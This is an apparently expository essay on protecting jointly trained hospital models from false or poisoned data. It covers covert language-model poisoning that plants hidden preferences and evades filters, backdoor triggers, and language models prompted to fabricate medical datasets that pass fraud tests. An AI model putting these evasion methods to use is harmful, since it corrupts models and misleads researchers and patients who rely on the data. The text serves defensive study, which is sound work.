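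Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, studied poison without a conspicuous phrase or topic. They instructed a model to favour a target, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, and collected short, ordinary-looking answers from it. They removed every answer that visibly referred to the target or expressed a liking for it, then fine-tuned models on the rest. These models still acquired the preference. When asked for their favourite religion, for example, they often chose Catholicism, while models trained on comparable clean data almost never did.

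The attack survived 11 defences applied to the data, including searches for unusual word frequencies, review by another language model, and rewriting every answer. One reviewing model had a full description of the attack and its target. None of the main filters flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, which was similar to their false-alarm rates on clean data. GPT-4.1 named Catholicism in 64% of test questions after a random tenth of the examples was removed as a control, and in 66% after the informed reviewer filtered the data. Rewriting the answers reduced the rate to 44%.

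Some defences did better on particular targets. For GPT-4.1 Mini, rewriting reduced the share of answers naming Ronald Reagan from 78% to 24%. A classifier trained on real examples of the poison eliminated the preference for Stalin, but the attack still worked for the other three targets. A real defender would probably not have such examples.

Draganov and colleagues found that the attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not their number. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples was as effective as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. They point out that this contradicts the pattern Souly and colleagues reported.

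Both results could be right, because the two attacks teach different things. The trigger in Souly and colleagues' experiments is absent from the clean text, which therefore contains almost no evidence about how to respond to it, and adding more clean text doesn't contradict the poisoned documents. Similarly, honest rows in a hospital table wouldn't contradict poisoned rows that had a combination of ordinary values found in no honest row. A general preference, by contrast, affects answers to everyday questions, so each clean answer may pull the model back towards its usual behaviour. Neither group tested this explanation directly.

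The evidence for a fixed number is also broader. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data by a factor of 100 in fine-tuning and tested several model sizes. Draganov and colleagues' comparison used one model, one target, and datasets of 5,000 and 10,000 examples, so it is uncertain whether the percentage rule holds over a wider range.

If both patterns hold, they require different precautions. Capping each contributor's share of the data would limit attacks that need a high percentage of poisoned records, though with only three hospitals, each would still supply about a third of the data. It would hardly affect attacks that need a fixed number of poisoned records. For example, if hospital B contributed 20,000 discharge notes, 250 poisoned ones would be 1.25% of its file.

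### A preference carried by number frequencies

Phantom Transfer builds on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output seems unrelated to the trait. In a typical experiment, a teacher model that prefers dogs writes lists of numbers, and a student model trained on those lists starts to prefer dogs too.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, investigated how much of the preference comes from the frequencies of the numbers alone. They took lists from an unbiased model and replaced every number with a random draw from the distribution of first numbers in the biased teacher's lists, so that no number depended on the prompt or the numbers before it.

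Pythia-160M, a small language model, answered "dog" with an average probability of 73% after training on the teacher's lists, 46% after training on the random draws, and 1% after training on an unbiased model's lists. The frequencies alone thus preserved 62% of the effect. They preserved 40% to 92% across four animals and three versions of the model, and 5% to 36% in four larger OLMo models tested with a preference for elephants.

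The preference depended on which numbers were common. Tang and colleagues also reassigned the frequencies to other numbers with the same number of digits, leaving the distribution just as uneven. In five of six comparisons, the preference fell almost to the level of the unbiased control.

Much of the poison in the Pythia experiments was therefore in a marginal distribution, which does not change when labels are exchanged. A declaration could easily include this distribution, but if a dishonest contributor computed it from the poisoned lists, the data would match the declaration. Comparing the lists with those from an unbiased copy of the same model, given the same prompts, might expose the difference. Across 11 versions of Pythia, teachers whose first numbers were concentrated on fewer values tended to transmit the preference more strongly, so some of the most effective lists may also be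 the easiest to recognise.

Tang and colleagues didn't test such a detector, and a suitable reference could be hard to find. Lists from another model or other prompts could have different frequencies for harmless reasons. A mismatch would give the hospitals a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't show whether the lists carried a preference or whether anyone had planted one.

Frequencies may also matter less in larger models that have learned to follow instructions. Tang and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which other researchers shuffled all of a teacher's numbers across its answers. The shuffling kept the overall frequencies but greatly reduced the transfer in GPT-4.1 nano and in Qwen and Gemma models. Unusual frequencies could still be a warning sign in such models. But if they carry little of the preference, a saboteur could make them look normal without losing much of the effect.

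Judging a whole contribution may be easier than finding its poisoned rows. Draganov and colleagues' classifier sorted single examples into five classes, one clean and four for different targets. It was right only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, which is too inaccurate to filter rows. But suppose it assigned 30% of the examples in a poisoned file to the saboteur's target and only 20% of those in a clean file. With 1,000 examples, that difference would be about eight standard errors, enough for the enclave to reject the file confidently. The hospitals would still need to know the possible targets and have poisoned examples to train the classifier on.

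### Attacks that the checks can stop

Many datasets can produce the same check result, so some poisoned file can probably pass, but this doesn't show that a particular saboteur will find one or that it will do much harm. Many published attacks were designed without considering defences. Koh and colleagues found that none of the existing attacks they tried could evade their filters, and even their own attack barely affected a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s.

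The filter that measured distance from the class average was essential, because without it an attacker could place false rows any distance from that average and change the model as much as they liked. Range checks similarly limit how far a false value can move an average. Two of the other filters, one based on nearest neighbours and the other on the main patterns of variation, contributed little.

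In Draganov and colleagues' tests, the word-frequency check and the reviewing model both missed Phantom Transfer but caught a simpler attack, finding every example in a standard backdoor dataset that used a conspicuous trigger word. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents might be just as easy to find, since each contained hundreds of randomly chosen words or word fragments, but the team didn't test whether a filter would remove them.

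Checks also force a saboteur to learn more about the data and the training procedure, but they may not add much computing time. One of Koh and colleagues' methods took 27 seconds to produce false emails that raised the spam filter's error to 17%, while another took almost five hours. Later attackers can reuse a fast method once it is published. Sealing the other hospitals' records and choosing some tests at random would probably hinder a saboteur more, because the saboteur could no longer rehearse the whole attack in advance.

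Other defences work during training, when the enclave can observe how the model responds to each row. Jagielski and colleagues' TRIM repeatedly fits a regression model to the rows with the smallest errors. It kept the model's error within 1% of an unpoisoned model's. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) studied slightly altered images that make a model misclassify one chosen picture. Only 8% of 500 poisoned images were responsible for the attack's success when the model was trained from scratch, compared with about 90% when only the last layer of an existing model was trained.

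Removing the images with the highest errors or the lowest confidence discarded many clean ones and missed much of the effective poison. Yang and colleagues instead removed images whose effect on the model's parameters differed from that of other images in the same class. This made the attacks much less successful and lowered accuracy only slightly. The hospitals could include a defence like this in the agreed training code, but it can't replace the checks before training, because an image's effect on the parameters can be measured only during training.

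## Why consistent data can still be false

Poisoning is only one way for a file to pass every check and still make the model's predictions worse. The checks test consistency, meaning that hospital B's file agrees with the schema, the permitted ranges and B's own declaration. The hospitals need the data to be true as well. Each row should describe a real stay correctly, and the rows together should fairly represent the patients whose readmissions the model will predict. A true record can also be inconsistent. For example, if a patient really weighs 260 kilograms, the correct weight exceeds the 250-kilogram limit.

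### What agreement proves

The argument against relying on agreement has four steps:

1. A dishonest hospital writes both its data and its declaration.
2. The checks use only these two things and a set of rules that the hospital has read.
3. False data and a false declaration can agree with each other and with the rules.
4. A pass is therefore no evidence that a dishonest hospital's data are true.

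Passing the checks is stronger evidence that a file is genuine when invented files fail more often. Suppose one hospital in 20 would submit invented data, and 95% of honest files pass. If invented files pass only 30% of the time because they were made carelessly, the chance that a file is invented falls from 5% to 1.6% once it has passed. If the people inventing data test and revise their files until they pass as often as honest ones, the chance stays at 5%, so passing is no evidence that a file is genuine.

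A hospital may also have published its figures before it had any motive to cheat. Suppose hospital B's annual report, written before anyone proposed the joint model, gave 22,000 stays and a readmission rate of 17.7%. B would then have to explain why its file has 20,000 rows and a rate of 15%. Old figures help only if B had no earlier reason to distort them, such as an insurer that pays less to hospitals with many readmissions. B could also invent rows that fit the old figures.

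Medical researchers make a related kind of advance statement when they register a trial's plan before starting. Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, examined 209 trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*, 35 of which had problems serious enough to justify retraction. Researchers had registered 94% of those 35 trials in advance and 93% of the others. The main outcome in the paper matched the registered one in 69% of the problematic trials and 82% of the rest, a difference that chance could explain. This evidence is indirect, because a registered plan contains no figures about the data, but it suggests that people who submit false data are capable of registering a plan first.

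The checks can also use evidence the contributor didn't write. For example, Lie and Maniatis propose comparing a phone's keyboard weights with what its user typed. Such evidence helps only if the contributor can't forge it too.

### Three false files that would pass

Hospital B could write a program that fills the age column to match a chosen histogram, draws weights from a bell curve and puts exactly 3,000 ones in the readmission column. If B computes its declaration from the result, every declared marginal distribution will match. But because the program fills each column separately, the relations between fields disappear. Suppose the three hospitals treat the same number of patients, half of them women, and that A and C readmit 20% of women and 10% of men. In B's table, about 15% of women and 15% of men are readmitted, so the difference in the combined data shrinks from 10 percentage points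 to about 6.7.

Language models can invent more lifelike tables. In *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity of Large Language Model-Generated Synthetic Rehabilitation Data*, Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026) calculated summary statistics for 12 fields from 1,000 real records of Japanese patients with hip fractures. They gave three models only those statistics and asked each to write 1,000 patient records with medically plausible relations between the fields. Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the share of every category exactly and the means and standard deviations almost exactly.

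The relations between fields were less accurate. Correlations in Gemini's table differed from the real ones by 0.105 on average and by up to 0.262. A regression trained on that table to predict how independent patients were at discharge explained 15% of the variation among the real patients, compared with 26% for a regression trained and tested on real records. For the table from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a regression explained 63% of the variation within the table, but the same kind of regression, trained on that table and tested on the real patients, did worse than predicting the average for everyone.

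Each model had only one attempt and no correlations to copy. A hospital with some real records could supply the correlations and keep trying until the table matched them.

A hospital can make its data misleading without inventing any rows, by leaving out inconvenient patients. Suppose hospital B had 22,000 stays, of which 3,900 led to a readmission, and it omits a ward with 2,000 stays and 900 readmissions. The remaining 20,000 rows are all genuine, but their readmission rate is 15% instead of 17.7%. A declaration computed from that file will match it exactly.

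Honest researchers also leave patients out. Momosaki and colleagues dropped 11,713 of 23,843 otherwise eligible records because the body-mass index or a daily-functioning score was missing, and acknowledge that this may have biased their sample. If hospital staff tend not to weigh the sickest patients, dropping incomplete rows removes those patients. It also reduces the missing-value rate to zero, which makes the file look better.

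Records that were accurate when collected can mislead a model once they are out of date. Suppose hospital C began visiting discharged patients at home in 2024, and its readmission rate fell from 15% to 10%. If it sends records from 2022, the model will learn the old risk. The readmission table has no dates, so the schema and range checks can't detect this. If each row included a discharge date, the code could catch an honest mix-up by rejecting old stays.

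A dishonest hospital could add 1,092 days to every date. That is exactly 156 weeks, so the difference between weekdays and weekends would remain. The usual dip in planned operations on Christmas Day would move to 21 December, but the code would detect this only if someone had included a test for it.

### False data in clinical trials

Medical journals provide some measured evidence of how often people submit false data and what it takes to notice it. Carlisle, an editor at *Anaesthesia*, assessed 526 trials that the journal received between February 2017 and March 2020 (*False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, 2020). He had a spreadsheet of each patient's values for 153 trials, and only the paper and its supporting documents for the others. He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought its false data were serious enough that the journal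 would have had to retract it.

| Evidence available | Trials | False data | "Zombie" trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual patient data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| No individual patient data | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

With a spreadsheet, Carlisle could colour cells by value to find repetition, plot each column in its original order, and look at the digits after the decimal point separately. In one trial that the journal had already published, which had 536 rows and 91 columns, he saw copied blocks only when he sorted the rows by age, height and weight.

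The table exaggerates the benefit of seeing the rows, because Carlisle didn't choose the 153 trials at random. Until March 2019 he asked for spreadsheets only when something looked suspicious, such as copied text or groups of patients that were unusually alike. After that, the journal routinely requested them for trials from the seven countries that submitted the most papers. An accompanying editorial, *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us* (Ioannidis, 2020), called the 153 trials a biased sample. Suspicion about particular papers doesn't explain the whole difference, however, because Carlisle found false data in 59 of the 137 spreadsheets from the later period, compared with 8 of the 16 from the earlier one.

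Comparing two methods on the same trials avoids much of this problem. Carlisle also ran a statistical test on every trial's summary figures to measure whether the groups of patients were more alike or more different at the start than random allocation would normally make them. Of the 73 trials in which he found false data, 61 had unremarkable results on this test, with p-values above 0.01. Low p-values had prompted most of the early requests for spreadsheets, so the test probably misses an even larger share of trials with false data than 61 in 73.

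The classifications also depend on one person's judgement. Carlisle writes that the paper "records my opinion", and Ioannidis points out that nobody measured whether a second assessor would have agreed. Carlisle knew where each trial came from and was less inclined to trust authors who had previously submitted a fatally flawed one. His category of false data includes impossible values and wrong calculations, which can be honest mistakes. The journal published two of the trials after their authors corrected what the editors considered minor, unintentional errors.

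Carlisle also missed false data. He noticed repeated sequences of numbers in one paper's spreadsheet only at the fourth revision, and the authors then explained that a medical student had made the data up. Ioannidis thinks Carlisle caught mainly blatant problems and that more skilful manipulators would have escaped detection. The 44% therefore can't be used as an estimate of fraud, and some of the trials that looked clean may have been false too.

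The enclave code could search automatically for repeated sequences and for participants shared between files. Carlisle discovered only when he reviewed the spreadsheets together that three trials from the same authors shared some participants, with altered ages, heights or weights. But according to Ioannidis, he spent an average of three hours on each trial with a spreadsheet. He could also follow up patterns that no rule had anticipated, which a blind check can't do.

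Carlisle mentions a case closer to sealed training. Two COVID-19 papers relied on confidential patient records from a company called Surgisphere. Both were retracted because all but one of the authors had no access to the records and could not vouch for them.

Inventing data that pass such checks used to take some skill, but language models have made it easier. In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (2025), Taloni, Coco and their colleagues had GPT-4o invent 12 datasets for fictional studies of eye disease. They ran 304 tests for signs of fabrication, and 103 found one. The signs included names that didn't match patients' sex, first visits on weekends, and patterns in the last digits of numbers.

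The team then gave detailed instructions for avoiding these faults to a customised version of the model. Only 14 of 304 tests found a problem in the next 12 datasets, and four of the datasets passed as authentic. A hospital that can read the agreed code could write similar instructions, and today's models are much more capable than GPT-4o.

### Averages that no data could produce

Sometimes arithmetic alone shows that a summary figure is false. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) introduced a check for psychology papers that finds averages that are impossible for the stated number of people. In its example, 28 people answer a question on a whole-number scale from 1 to 7, and the reported mean is 5.19. The 28 answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 145 gives a mean of 5.18 and 146 gives 5.21, so no set of answers gives 5.19.

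Brown and Heathers were able to apply the test to 71 recent articles, and 36 of them contained at least one impossible mean. They asked for the data behind 21 articles and received nine datasets, all of which confirmed an error. The test can't show whether an error came from a typing mistake, a wrong sample size or deliberate manipulation.

GRIM also loses power as the sample grows. With 75 people, about three-quarters of two-decimal endings are possible, so a randomly wrong mean has a 75% chance of passing. From 100 people upwards, practically every two-decimal mean passes. If a file has 20,000 rows and records age in whole years, a hospital would have to declare the mean age to at least five decimal places before GRIM could catch any errors, and at five places a randomly wrong mean would still pass 20% of the time. The test could be more useful for small groups, such as 28 patients with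 a rare diagnosis.

GRIM can also raise false alarms. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) warns that this can happen when researchers calculate ages in fractions of a year or leave some participants out of a mean. The hospitals' schema requires whole-number ages, which rules out the first cause.

In sealed training, the enclave can recompute the mean from the rows, so GRIM mainly helps people judge a declaration before the data arrive. GRIM can't detect invented rows if the hospital computes their mean correctly. Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, describe this as a blind spot of GRIM and several similar tests.

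### Evidence from outside the file

National health statistics are the easiest outside evidence to obtain, but checking data against them wrongly fails specialist clinics such as hospital C's. It also does little to catch a cheat, who can look up the statistics and invent data to match.

Signatures made at the point of measurement are harder to forge. Suppose every glucose meter holds its own private key and signs each reading together with the patient's number, the time and a counter that rises by one with each test. The enclave verifies the signature before it converts any units. Hospital B can then no longer type in a false reading or move an old one to a later date. If B must submit every reading from a meter, a gap in the counter will also show that it left some out.

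This assumes that nobody has extracted the meter's key, that the meter is accurate, and that the blood came from the right patient. A meter will also sign a reading from a bottle of test solution. Diagnosis codes and readmission labels don't come from an instrument, so someone else would have to sign them, perhaps an insurer that pays for the stays.

A hospital's own signature proves much less. *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain* (Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2018) describes an enclave-based training system, CalTrain, in which the enclave confirms which registered contributor sent each record and discards data from anyone else. The paper notes that this doesn't stop a legitimate contributor from sending bad data.

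The enclave can also compare a file with the other hospitals' files, which B can't read while inventing its own. B's generated table would clearly fail this comparison because, with 10,000 women at each hospital, readmission rates of 15% at B and 20% at A differ by more than nine standard errors.

The review *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management* reports that organisers of clinical trials use similar comparisons to find treatment centres with irregular data, and that US and European regulators recommend the practice. *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring* (de Viron, Trotta and colleagues, 2021) used software based on mixed-effects models, which allow for ordinary variation between centres when testing whether one is unusual.

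Three hospitals are too few to establish what ordinary variation looks like. The method also assumes that most contributors are right. If B and C use the same faulty software, A's correct data will look like the exception.

### Tracing harm to a contributor

Some evidence appears only after the model has made mistakes. For every training record, CalTrain stores the label, the contributor, a hash and a fingerprint. The fingerprint is a list of numbers from the trained network's second-to-last layer, and records that the network treats alike have similar fingerprints. When a user notices a wrong prediction, the investigation has four steps:

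1. The user computes the fingerprint of the input that led to the wrong prediction.
2. The system finds the training records with the closest fingerprints among those that carry the wrongly predicted label.
3. Investigators ask the contributors of those records for the originals.
4. They compare hashes to confirm that these are the records used in training.

Gu and colleagues tried this on a face-recognition model with a backdoor. The model identified any face with a particular stamp in the corner as the actor A. J. Buckley. For a stamped picture of the director Ridley Scott, the nine closest training images were all poisoned. For a stamped picture of the actress Eleanor Tomlinson, the nine closest included three ordinary pictures of women that carried Buckley's name by mistake. The team then inspected the 1,000 images listed under that name in the original public dataset. At least 243 showed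 someone else, and another 260 were no longer available.

The method works only if someone notices the harm and contributors keep their records and hand them over, which patient-privacy law might not allow. Even then, a similar fingerprint is only a clue to which records caused the mistake.

Tracing works better for a backdoor than for the three false files. Hospital B's generated table changes many predictions slightly, so no small group of records is responsible. If B left patients out, there are no records of them to find, and the closest fingerprints belong to other patients. Outdated records would turn out to be genuine. Still, the prospect of an investigation may deter a hospital with a reputation to lose.

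Finding out why data are false also takes an investigation. *INSPECT-SR*, which presents a tool for judging whether medical trials are trustworthy, warns against using the tool as a test for fraud, because it generally can't rule out honest error. The hospitals could agree in advance to let an independent auditor visit any of them and compare randomly chosen rows with the original medical records. If 250 of B's 20,000 rows are false and the auditor can recognise a false row, a sample of 100 has a 72% chance of including at least one.

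To find omitted patients, the auditor has to choose stays from B's admissions register and look for them in the file. If B left out 2,000 of its 22,000 stays, a sample of 100 would almost certainly include some of them, unless B had also removed them from the register.
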